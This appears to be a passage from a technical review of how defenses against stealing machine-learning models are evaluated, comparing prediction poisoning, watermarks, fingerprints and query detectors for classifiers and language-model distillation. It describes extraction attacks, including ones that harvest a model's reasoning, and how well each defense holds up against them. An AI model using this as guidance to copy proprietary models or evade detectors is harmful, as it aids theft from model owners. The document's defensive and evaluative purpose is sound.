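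The paper's other main claim, that the attacker needs up to 64 times more queries, comes from a comparison of two attacks on an undefended digit classifier. An attacker who used the class probabilities reached 97% fidelity with 300 images, while one who used only the top class reached 96% with 19,200. Lee and colleagues reason that their defense forces attackers to discard the probabilities, so they treat this gap as the increase in queries caused by the defense. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only fourfold, and the attacker who used only the top class reached 78% fidelity, close to the 82% available without a defense.

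Prediction Poisoning, by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, mixes the clean output with a harmful one:

$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\, p^*$$

The harmful output $p^*$ gives all its probability to a single class. The owner tries each class on a stand-in for the attacker's model and picks the one that turns the training update furthest from its normal direction. The owner then sets $\alpha$ as high as possible while keeping the L1 distance between the clean and released outputs within a limit. For example, suppose the clean output is 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% truck, and the harmful class is truck. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the service releases 56% cat, 20% dog and 24% truck. The top class is still cat, and the L1 distance is 0.38.

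Orekondy and colleagues tested four attacks with 50,000 queries each and measured the copy's accuracy on the victim's test set. The strongest attack used natural photographs chosen independently of the victim's training data. Against this attack, the defense reduced the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, and reduced the victim's accuracy by less than one point. For a classifier of 200 bird species, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's by two points.

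The cost looks much larger in L1 distance. On digits, Prediction Poisoning needed a distance of 0.95 to bring the copy's accuracy below 80%. A change of that size can reduce a 99% confidence to about 52%. Users who read only the top class would notice almost nothing, but the confidence scores would mislead anyone who needed them.

The formula also explains why accuracy hardly changes at first and then collapses. If the model is nearly certain, the harmful class overtakes the correct one only when $\alpha$ passes one half. When Kariyappa and Qureshi raised $\alpha$ past that point, the victim's accuracy fell to zero, so a customer would have gotten better answers from the stolen copies of the digit and flower classifiers, which stayed close to 50% accurate.

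Mazeika and colleagues' gradient redirection also limits the L1 distance, but it pushes the attacker's training in a direction that the owner chooses. If $G$ contains the gradients of the stand-in's log-probabilities, with one row per class, and $z$ is the chosen direction, the owner solves

$$\max_{p'}\;\langle G^{\mathsf T}p',\, z\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p'-p\|_1 \le \varepsilon,$$

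where $p'$ must also be a valid set of probabilities. The entries of $Gz$ show how far each class would push the training in the direction $z$. The best solution takes up to $\varepsilon/2$ of probability from the classes with the lowest values and gives it to the class with the highest. The owner can find $Gz$ without computing a gradient for every class, which is why this defense is faster than Prediction Poisoning.

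Mazeika and colleagues test defenses against an attacker who chooses all the images in advance and trains on the released probabilities. In some tests the images show the same kinds of things as the victim's training data, and in others they don't. They measure the copy's error on the victim's test set and compare all the defenses at fixed levels of either added victim error (one, two or five points) or L1 distance (0.1, 0.2 or 0.5).

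### Comparing defenses at equal cost

Wang, Yang and Ding give this kind of comparison a formal basis in a framework called Model Privacy. Let $f^*$ be the victim, $X_i$ a legitimate user's queries and $\tilde Y_i$ the released answers. The utility loss of a defense $M$ is the average harm to the user over $n$ queries:

$$\text{Utility loss}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_U\big(f^*(X_i),\,\tilde Y_i\big)\big]$$

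The function $\ell_U$ represents what the user cares about. The privacy level measures how far the attacker's copy $\hat f_n$ remains from the victim after $n$ queries:

$$PL_n(M) = \inf_{\text{attacks}}\;\sup_{f^*}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_D(f^*, \hat f_n)\big]$$

The infimum means the attacker uses the best available combination of queries and training method. The supremum means this attack is judged on the victim it copies worst, of those considered. A higher privacy level is better for the owner, but Wang, Yang and Ding compare defenses only within the same level of utility loss. They liken this to statistical testing, where researchers fix the false positive rate before asking which test detects the most real effects.

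Two defenses with the same utility loss can differ greatly in how well they protect a model. Suppose a service estimates house prices. One defense adds or subtracts \$10,000 at random, and another always adds \$10,000. Both produce the same squared error. But a copy trained on enough answers averages out the random errors, but learns the constant one. Wang, Yang and Ding prove similar results for several kinds of attacker. For a simple two-class model that returns only labels, randomly and independently flipping fewer than half of the labels doesn't slow the rate at which the copy's error shrinks.

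An attacker who knows a few real sale prices could estimate the constant error and subtract it. Defenses with the same squared error can also affect customers differently. A constant error doesn't affect someone deciding which of two houses is worth more, but random errors could reverse the order. An evaluator therefore has to choose $\ell_U$ with actual customers in mind.

Comparing defenses at one level of cost can still mislead, because the ranking may change at another. A trade-off curve shows the copy's accuracy at each level of cost as the owner increases the strength of the defense. Here are two invented curves:

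| Accuracy lost by the victim | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's accuracy, defense A | 85% | 70% | 68% | 66% | 65% |
| Copy's accuracy, defense B | 85% | 80% | 74% | 60% | 45% |

A is better by ten points when legitimate users lose one point, but B is better by 20 when they lose ten. If the curves are straight between the values in the table, they cross at a loss of 3.5 points, where both copies are 67% accurate. Researchers could therefore make either defense look better by choosing where to compare them. Comparing the defenses at unequal losses can mislead even more. If someone tested A at a loss of five points and B at a loss of two, A would seem better by eight points, although B is better by six when both are tested at a loss of five.

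Neither curve is better overall, so the choice depends on how much accuracy the owner can give up. A hospital unwilling to lose more than one point of accuracy might choose A. If one curve were lower everywhere, the owner could choose that defense without first setting a limit.

Curves from real experiments also cross. The table shows the error of copies that Mazeika and colleagues trained on a CIFAR-10 classifier's responses to CIFAR-100 images. Higher error means better protection. Without a defense, the copy's error was 10.2%.

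| Defense | Victim's error up 1 point | Victim's error up 5 points | L1 distance 0.1 | L1 distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation | 12.7% | 21.7% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 15.1% | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Gradient redirection | 17.5% | 22.4% | 10.6% | 17.0% |

Of the three defenses, gradient redirection is best when the victim model can lose only one point of accuracy, and Prediction Poisoning is best when it can lose five. The ranking also depends on how the harm to users is measured. When the limit is an L1 distance of 0.5 instead, gradient redirection is clearly ahead and Prediction Poisoning comes last. At 0.1, none of the three has much effect.

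Mazeika and colleagues average the L1 distance over the attacker's queries rather than customers' inputs. This average is a poor measure of the harm to customers from a defense such as Adaptive Misinformation, which deliberately treats unfamiliar queries differently. Averaging over customers' inputs would probably give that defense a smaller distance and might improve its ranking.

Khaled and colleagues applied both limits in their test on the same pair of datasets, allowing at most five points of added error and an L1 distance of at most 0.9. The copy's error was 27.24% under Prediction Poisoning and 27.25% under gradient redirection. Mazeika and colleagues had also left out results with an L1 distance above 1.0, so Prediction Poisoning's lead in their test may depend on the networks they used or on their slightly looser limit. Setting both limits is a sensible default because, with only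 one, a defense can appear to do less harm to legitimate users by shifting that harm to the measure without a limit.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even a detector that leaves most customers' answers unchanged can flag far more legitimate users than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector flags 99% of attackers and 1% of legitimate users. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag about 100 legitimate users and, almost always, the one attacker, so only about 1% of flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

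In general, if a share $\pi$ of accounts are attackers, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of flagged accounts that are attackers} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the flagged accounts to be attackers, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. If a detector raises no alarms on 1,000 legitimate accounts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 3% of flagged accounts would be attackers.

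The same detector would do much better on a service where one account in 100 belonged to an attacker, because about half the accounts it flagged would belong to attackers. On a test set with equal numbers of attackers and customers, 99% of them would. An evaluator should therefore report the detection and false alarm rates separately, so that each provider can apply its own estimate of how common attackers are.

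The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per batch of queries or per customer. Liu and colleagues calibrate detectors on batches of ordinary queries, then test them on new ordinary and attack batches of the same size. If each ordinary batch has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a customer who sends 100 batches has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Real errors are probably not independent, because the same unusual customers are likely to trigger the detector repeatedly. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that heavy legitimate use can resemble an attack, so providers keep false alarm rates low and let some attackers through.

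One proposal is to add noise to a flagged account's answers instead of blocking the account. Its proponents argue that the provider can then flag accounts more freely, because a mistake does less harm. But a customer who gets noisy answers may trust them, whereas a blocked customer knows something is wrong and can complain.

Average accuracy can almost completely hide the harm to wrongly flagged customers. Suppose the model is normally 90% accurate, the noise reduces this to 76.5% for flagged accounts, and the provider wrongly flags 1% of its customers. Accuracy averaged over all customers falls by only 0.135 points, but each wrongly flagged customer loses 13.5 points. An evaluator can show this harm by reporting accuracy for those customers separately.

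## Measuring theft from language models

Fidelity is easy to measure for a classifier because two labels either match or don't. Two language models, however, almost never write the same answer word for word. Even if the substitute model picks the victim's next token 99% of the time while the two texts are still identical, the chance that a 200-token answer matches completely is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. After the first difference, the texts can use different words and still make the same points. If the victim samples its answers, two of its own answers to the same prompt would often differ too.

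Evaluators instead use separate measures for what the copy can do, how closely its answers resemble the victim's, and how well it writes.

### Task scores, similarity and repetition

Capability is the counterpart of a classifier's accuracy. The copy answers questions that have known answers, and the evaluator reports the share it gets right. Liu and colleagues, whose October 2026 benchmark uses all three kinds of measure, average the scores from six sets of questions. Five of the sets are multiple choice. For these, the researchers compute the probability the copy assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer. Only GSM8K, a set of school math problems, requires a written solution. A copy can therefore get a good average even if its writing has become much worse.

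For fidelity, Liu and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares two texts by meaning as well as wording:

1. A language model (here RoBERTa-large) turns every token of both answers into a vector that depends on the words around it.
2. For each token in the copy's answer, the evaluator finds the most similar token in the victim's answer. The average of these similarities is the precision, $P$.
3. The same search in the other direction gives the recall, $R$.
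4. The score $F$ combines the two.

If $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the vectors for the copy's answer and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those for the victim's, then

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(s_j, v_i), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(s_j, v_i), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision falls if the copy adds material that the victim's answer lacks, and recall falls if the copy leaves material out.

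Even unrelated English sentences get a high $F$, so evaluators usually rescale it to $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average $F$ for unrelated sentences. A rescaled score of 1 means the texts are identical, and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated sentences. The score is negative when $F$ is below $b$. If $b$ is 0.83, a raw score of 0.89 becomes 0.35.

BERTScore can score wrong answers too high and correct answers too low. "The train leaves at 9:15" and "The train leaves at 9:50" get almost the same score as two identical sentences, even though the times differ. A bare "42" scores badly against a full worked solution that ends in 42. RoBERTa-large also processes only about 512 tokens at a time, so the score covers only the beginning of a long answer unless the evaluator splits it.

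Such a score gives a reconnaissance attacker little information, because it doesn't show whether the copy repeats the victim's mistakes. An evaluator worried about reconnaissance can ask the victim and the copy questions with short, checkable answers and count how often both give the same wrong answer.

To measure output quality, Liu and colleagues count repeated phrases. Rep-4 is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one:

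$$\text{Rep-4} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-token sequences}}{\text{total number of four-token sequences}}$$

"The cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat" has nine four-word sequences, six of them different, so its Rep-4 is 0.33. A low score doesn't mean an answer is good, since a short wrong answer seldom repeats anything.

### Six attacks, three rankings

Liu and colleagues ran six attacks on the same victim, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and trained each copy starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each attack could send 1,000 queries and received only text in return. Four attacks drew their prompts from a pool of 100,000, with 80% from real chatbot conversations and the rest from public question sets. Model Leeching put prompts from the pool into templates. QEDKS started with three questions of its own and expanded them into 498 templated prompts and 499 follow-ups.

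| Attack | What the copy learns from | Task accuracy | Fidelity (BERTScore) | Rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The victim's answers as they come | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer text extracted from each reply | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | Comparisons of the victim's answers with the copy's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | Pairs in which the victim's answer counts as better than the copy's | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
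| GAD | Feedback from a model that learns to tell the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | Full answers to its own prompts | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

Model Leeching came within a tenth of a point of the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity. QEDKS had the highest fidelity but was two points less accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Model Leeching keeps only the solution from each reply, which they say is why its copy can solve the problems without sounding like the victim. Based on this table, a thief who wants a cheap working model would choose Model Leeching, and one who wants to pass off a product as the victim would choose QEDKS.

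Accuracy also differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GAD's copy was the best of the six on the math problems, at 86.05%, but got only 35.10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Model Leeching's copy got 63.35% on MMLU. More than half of the four-token sequences in the open-ended answers from GAD's copy were repeats.

Liu and colleagues varied the budget for four of the attacks and found that larger budgets did not reliably produce better copies. Each cell below gives accuracy, fidelity and Rep-4.

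| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 0.343 / 0.12 | 61.10% / 0.337 / 0.12 | 60.54% / 0.139 / 0.46 |
| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 / 0.12 | 61.12% / 0.338 / 0.12 | 61.44% / 0.159 / 0.41 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 / 0.12 | 61.05% / 0.073 / 0.06 | 56.30% / −0.009 / 0.05 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 / 0.12 | 59.10% / 0.349 / 0.12 | 57.69% / 0.350 / 0.12 |

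The SeqKD copy had almost the same accuracy with 10,000 queries as with 100, but its answers had become repetitive and much less like the victim's. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed this, because five-sixths of that score comes from questions on which the copy writes nothing.

### What the copy could do before the theft

Liu and colleagues don't report the starting model's accuracy or BERTScore, so neither table shows how much the attackers gained. With 100 queries, the SeqKD copy had 60.70% accuracy and a fidelity of 0.343, and the other attacks came close to that. SeqKD trains once through its data in batches of 32, so 100 answers amount to three or four small updates, which can hardly have changed the model. The starting model therefore probably had about the same scores. It comes from the same developer as the victim and has also been trained as a chat assistant,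 so some resemblance between their answers is to be expected.

If this estimate is right, none of the six attacks made the model noticeably more capable on average with 1,000 queries, and three of them made its answers less like the victim's. Model Leeching's 61.05% would then mostly reflect ability that anyone could download for free, and its low fidelity would show how far training on extracted answers had changed the model's style. The two rankings still differ, but the difference may reflect what each kind of training does to a model's writing more than how much each attacker stole.

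Scoring the starting model on the same questions and prompts would settle this, and it costs one evaluation run with no training.

### Four aims for ten defenses

The ten defenses in the benchmark have four different aims, and each needs its own measurement and its own comparison.

| Aim | Defenses tested | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the copy less capable | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | Change in the copy's accuracy and fidelity | A copy trained on clean answers |
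| Leave a mark that survives training | Antidistillation fingerprinting, GINSEW, Radioactivity | Strength of the mark in the copy | A copy trained on unmarked answers |
| Detect the attacker's queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | Detection and false alarm rates | Ordinary users' queries |
| Prove that a suspect model is a copy | DuFFin | How well a score separates copies from other models | Models that nobody copied from the victim |

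These measures aren't interchangeable because they support different actions. An owner who detects the queries can close the account before the attacker has collected much. A mark may give the owner evidence for a lawsuit after the theft, but it doesn't prevent it.

### The same defense against different attacks

For the defense tests, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, as the starting model. DOGe retrains a model's last layer to make its answers poor training data, and Trace Rewriting uses a language model to rewrite each answer before release. The table gives the accuracy and fidelity of the copies at 1,000 queries.

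| Defense | SeqKD copy | SODA copy | QEDKS copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.62% / −0.019 | 57.68% / 0.043 | 63.34% / 0.142 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 56.79% / −0.044 | 58.26% / 0.041 | 59.83% / −0.074 |
| DOGe | 56.55% / −0.042 | 57.48% / 0.043 | 63.77% / 0.180 |
| Trace Rewriting | 57.28% / −0.024 | 57.09% / 0.037 | 62.56% / 0.090 |

Only Trace Rewriting lowered the accuracy of all three copies, by less than a point each. Antidistillation sampling slightly raised the accuracy of the SODA copy. DOGe was most effective against SeqKD but raised the accuracy of the QEDKS copy. QEDKS was the best attack in every row, so an attacker free to choose would use it. Against QEDKS, antidistillation sampling lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.5 points and Trace Rewriting lowered it by 0.8.

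Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack uses the answers. SODA, for example, turns them into preference pairs, which may weaken the defense's effect. The differences may also come from the amount of training. At 1,000 queries, SeqKD makes about 31 updates to the model. QEDKS makes about 125, each with a learning rate ten times as high. SODA starts from the SeqKD copy and adds one pass at a learning rate lower than SeqKD's. If a copy learns little from clean answers, spoiling those answers can't make it much worse. The undefended SeqKD copy had a fidelity below zero, which suggests that it had barely learned to answer like the victim. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving every attack the same amount of training.

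The benchmark does not measure how these defenses changed the victim's own answers. The defense claim therefore omits U, the loss to customers, and these results don't show whether the 3.5 points came with a small loss or a large one.

### When accuracy rises and fidelity falls

The measures give the most sharply conflicting results for antidistillation fingerprinting, which nudges the victim's word choices according to a secret key in the hope that a copy will pick up the same habit. In the tests with rewriting attackers, which used the Llama models again, a SeqKD copy trained on clean answers had 58.29% accuracy and a fidelity of 0.374. A copy trained on fingerprinted answers had a higher accuracy of 60.29% but a lower fidelity of 0.325, so fingerprinting helped the thief by the first measure and made the copy worse by the second.

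Neither shows how well the method works, because its purpose is attribution. Customers also read the answers, so a good fingerprint should hardly affect them, and a copy trained on good answers will perform well. Small changes in wording can also make the copy resemble the clean victim less without reducing what the copy knows.

The two-point rise may not be real. The main comparison of attacks gives 61.10% and 0.337 for what should be the same clean baseline, with the same attack, models and budget. The two baselines therefore differ by 2.8 points, which is more than the rise. With the Qwen models, the fingerprint changed the SeqKD copy's accuracy by a quarter of a point and its fidelity by 0.001.

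The method did fail on the measure that matters for it, the detector's score. The score is $-\log_{10}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong in a model that never learned the fingerprint. For the SeqKD copies, the score was zero with and without the fingerprint, which corresponds to $p = 1$, or no evidence. Accuracy and fidelity changed only slightly, so an evaluator who tracked only those two metrics would have missed that the owner couldn't recognize the copy.

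### Marks need a clean comparison

Radioactivity, another marking method, shows how such a test works. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the victim becomes more likely to generate tokens from that quarter. If the copy learns this bias, more than 25% of its tokens will come from the selected quarters. Out of 1,000 tokens, a model that did not copy the victim should generate about 250 from these quarters, with a standard deviation of about 14. A suspect model that generates 300 is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected count, which would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tests.

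That calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, and real text is not so well behaved. Liu and colleagues ran the detector on copies trained on marked and unmarked answers and got these p-values, where a smaller value means stronger evidence:

| Attack | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
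| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The detector gave equally strong results for QEDKS copies trained with and without marked answers, so the odds of one in 40 million against an innocent explanation in the last column do not show that the mark survived. Repetition is one possible cause. If a copy uses a stock phrase hundreds of times, the test counts one coincidence as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. For SODA, the mark seems to have made the evidence weaker.

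GINSEW hides a regular wave in the victim's token probabilities and looks for the same wave in the suspect's. All its scores in the benchmark were below $10^{-19}$, so their differences are most likely rounding error. Liu and colleagues conclude that watermarks don't consistently survive training. This is a fair summary of the results, but it may underrate the methods, since some of these copies had hardly trained.

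They also tested two attackers who rewrite the marked answers before training on them, one by paraphrasing with DIPPER and the other by translating the text into French and back. Liu and colleagues sensibly count this as evasion only if the mark had first raised the detector's score above that of a clean copy. Only Radioactivity met this condition. Its p-value was 0.901 for the clean copy, 0.309 for the marked one, 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation. They count this as a partial weakening of the mark, but there was little to weaken, because a p-value of 0.309 is already far too high to establish theft in court.

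The rewriting badly damaged the copies. Across the three marking methods, fidelity fell from 0.33–0.38 to 0.14–0.17 with paraphrasing and to below 0.09 with translation. Accuracy after translation was 49–51%, probably well below that of the untouched starting model. An attacker would discard such a copy. The paraphrasing and translation tools were crude, though, and a general language model like the one that defeated Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense would be a harder test of any mark that survived them.

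### Proving lineage and spotting queries

DuFFin measures how often the suspect and victim models agree on 508 multiple-choice questions, without planting anything in the answers. This agreement rate is the ordinary fidelity metric for classifiers. The owner hopes that copies will agree with the victim more often than other models do.

| Model | Relation to the victim | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Same developer, not a copy | 70.5% |
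| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Same developer, not a copy | 54.7% |
| QEDKS copy | Copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Different developer | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model for the copies | 27.8% |
| SODA copy | Copy | 25.4% |
| SeqKD copy | Copy | 25.2% |

Liu and colleagues summarize this with the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen model that isn't a copy. A test no better than chance gets 0.5. Three copies and four other models make 12 pairs, and the copy scores higher in only two of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.167. An owner who relied on this score would usually accuse the wrong model.

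Models from the victim's own developer are a demanding comparison because they probably share much of its training data. But only one of the three copies agreed with the victim more often than even the Mistral model did. The table also contains the benchmark's only measurement of the starting model, which agreed with the victim slightly more often than the SeqKD and SODA copies did. By this measure, those two attacks had not brought the model any closer to the victim, so a lineage test had little to detect.

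The query detectors show the opposite pattern. MMD compares a batch of queries with ordinary traffic, and SEAT looks for queries that are too similar to each other. Both flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS. Of the batches from SeqKD, whose prompts are mostly real user questions, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. PRADA, which was designed for image classifiers, flagged no QEDKS batches and one SeqKD batch.

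Detection can also limit how capable a stolen copy is. QEDKS made the best copy of the Qwen victim, which scored 63.34%. If a detector forces the attacker to use SODA instead, the best undetected copy scores 57.68%, 5.7 points lower. That is a larger drop than any of the three defenses designed to reduce capability achieved.

The false alarm rates are too uncertain to support such a conclusion yet, because Liu and colleagues tested each detector on only four batches of ordinary queries. PRADA's false alarm rate of 25% comes from flagging one of those batches. A detector that flagged none could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

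### DistillGuard and its fixed attacker

In *DistillGuard*, by contrast, Jiang uses the same attacker throughout and varies only the defense. The victim is always Qwen3-14B, and the naive attacker starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang also stores the victim's clean answers and applies each defense to the same set, so random variation in the answers can't affect the comparison.

For each benchmark, Jiang calculates two ratios:

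$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{copy's score with the defense}}{\text{copy's score without it}} \qquad \text{DC} = 1 - \frac{\text{victim's score with the defense}}{\text{victim's score without it}}$$

An ideal defense has a low DE, which means the stolen copy is poor, and a DC near zero, which means customers are not harmed. The nine settings are three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and the removal of reasoning. This table shows the strongest setting of each kind.

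| Defense | Copy's math score | Copy's programming score | Copy's conversation score (1 to 10) | DC on math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 0.079 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.235 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.130 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.839 |

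The wrong answers reduced the victim's math score from 78.4% to about 60% but the copy's by only about one point, so nearly all the harm fell on customers. Paraphrasing had no effect on the copy's programming, but it lowered the victim's programming score by 9% to 12% because the paraphraser sometimes broke the code.

Averaging DE across skills hides some of the differences between them. Removing the reasoning gives a DE of 0.463 for math, 1.026 for programming and 0.944 for conversation. Jiang's overall DE is the mean of the three, 0.811. A defense that reduced every skill by about a fifth would get the same overall DE.

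DE also doesn't account for the starting model's performance. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already solve 65% of the math problems, an attacker could always keep that model, so no defense could push the attacker's DE below 0.96. Values near 1 would then mean that there was little to steal, not that the defenses were weak. The conversation scores may also be biased, as Jiang acknowledges, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned them. The copies started from that same model, and it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

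Using a fixed attacker allows a clean comparison of defenses, but the conclusion applies only to that attacker. Liu and colleagues would have judged antidistillation sampling useless if they had tested it only with SODA, and the best of the three if they had tested it only with QEDKS. Jiang's attacker at least trains seriously, with about 1,900 updates at the higher learning rate, which gives a harmful answer ample opportunity to have an effect.

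### What providers report

Companies that sell language models use another measure, the volume of data extracted, which doesn't show how good the distillers' models are. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company measures this in reasoning tokens and quotes the number extracted as "10 to 100 times lower".

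The two can differ widely, because learning curves flatten. When the CIFAR-10 attackers in *Attackers Can Do Better* went from 45,000 original images to 5,000, a cut of 89%, the copy's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 89.1%. The remaining volume could also be large. A cut of 90 to 99% in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million, at least 16 times the largest budget in either benchmark. The company can also count only the distillers it knows about, so if the new methods drove some of them to less conspicuous accounts, the figure would improve although the theft continued.

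Anthropic has also tested the quality of copies under a different defense, which summarizes the model's reasoning. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October announcement, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Summarizing therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points on this benchmark, but the result does not show the effect of harvesting 90% less. As Javaheri and colleagues argued in September 2026, testing a copy only before further reinforcement learning can overstate the protection.

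许 also reports that the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning has a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and that Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since late September. A customer who sends 100,000 ordinary requests could therefore have up to 100 of them blocked and still pay for them. The company also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who are paying customers.

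OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on November 20. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the success rate of internal attacks to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who keeps trying the same methods would need about 500 attempts per success instead of two. Whether that stops a campaign depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before OpenAI closes the accounts, and whether they find a method that wasn't in the tests.

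OpenAI also trained copies on coding and defensive security work. Those trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. This supports protecting the exact reasoning, but again doesn't show how much worse a distiller's model is under the new defenses. A provider could measure this by training one copy on as much data as distillers used to collect and another on as much as they collect now, and publishing both scores.

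## Choosing baselines and reaching a verdict

The score of a substitute model copied from a defended victim means little on its own. The evaluator also needs to train control models to find out how well the copy would have scored without the defense, and how well the attacker could have done without access to the victim.

### Control models

| Control | What the attacker trains on | What it measures |
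|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | The same inputs with the victim's clean outputs | What the attack achieves without the defense |
| Hard-label copy | The same inputs with only the clean top class | What the attacker keeps after discarding the probabilities |
| No-theft baseline | Anything available without querying the victim | What the attacker could have had anyway |

The hard-label copy matters most for defenses that alter class probabilities, because they have to beat the simple alternative of returning only the top class. For a language model that returns only text, the nearest equivalent is a copy trained on final results without the reasoning.

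The no-theft baseline takes the most thought. Someone who wants an image classifier could start from a pretrained network and label some images by hand. For a language model, they could use an open model as downloaded or train it on public problems that come with solutions. The evaluator should try the realistic options and use the best one as the baseline, since an attacker would also choose the best. *DOGe* (2025), which proposes one of the language model defenses that Liu and colleagues tested, reports results for both the unmodified student model and the student distilled from the defended teacher, so readers can see whether the theft was worthwhile.

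The victim's answers may add little to what the attacker already has. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an attacker part of the victim's own training data and trained three copies on it, using the victim's probabilities, its top classes and the true labels respectively. The three were almost equally accurate, and with 30% of the training data they also learned at about the same speed. If an attacker already has those true labels, a copy of the undefended victim has almost no advantage over the no-theft baseline for a defense to remove.

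That attacker's only reason to steal would be to get labels more cheaply. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labeling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost \$2,000 at Google or \$2,400 (four cents per image) at Amazon. At Amazon's old price of \$0.0001 per prediction, a label from the victim would cost 1/400 as much. But an attack that sends 20 million generated images would cost \$2,000 at that price, about as much as the human labels. A fair no-theft baseline therefore has the same budget as the attack. For example, an attacker with \$200 to spend on queries could buy 5,000 human labels instead.

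Pretraining can also make a theft look more effective than it was. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, one pretrained copy reached 96.67% accuracy while its victim had 93.61%, so some of the copy's ability probably came from pretraining. The paper suggests training the copy's architecture on the true labels to see how well that architecture suits the task. The same run can serve as the no-theft baseline for an attacker who could get those labels.

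Papers use "baseline" to mean different things, so readers should check each paper's definition. Jiang uses the word for the clean copy, and Libon and colleagues use "undistilled baseline" for the starting model. In Oliynyk and colleagues' recommendations, baselines are earlier attacks with the same threat model. Shafran and colleagues' "baseline attacker" queries the victim only with images from its training data.

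### The share of the attacker's gain removed

With these controls, an evaluator can calculate how much of the benefit of stealing the defense takes away:

$$\text{Share removed} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{defended}}{\text{clean} - \text{no-theft}}$$

Each term is a model's score on the same metric and test inputs. A share of 0% means the defense had no effect on the copy, and 100% means the copy is no better than what the attacker could have had without stealing.

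Here is an invented defense for a victim with 90% accuracy:

| Metric | No-theft | Clean | Defended | Gain from theft | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 86% | 84% | 16 points | 12.5% |
| Fidelity | 72% | 90% | 78% | 18 points | 67% |
| Transferability | 52% | 60% | 55% | 8 points | 62.5% |

The defense fails against a thief. The copy keeps 14 of the 16 points of accuracy that stealing added, and at 84% accuracy it competes with the victim almost as well as it would at 86%. The owner can't use this result to claim that the defense protects the business or to justify relaxing account limits.

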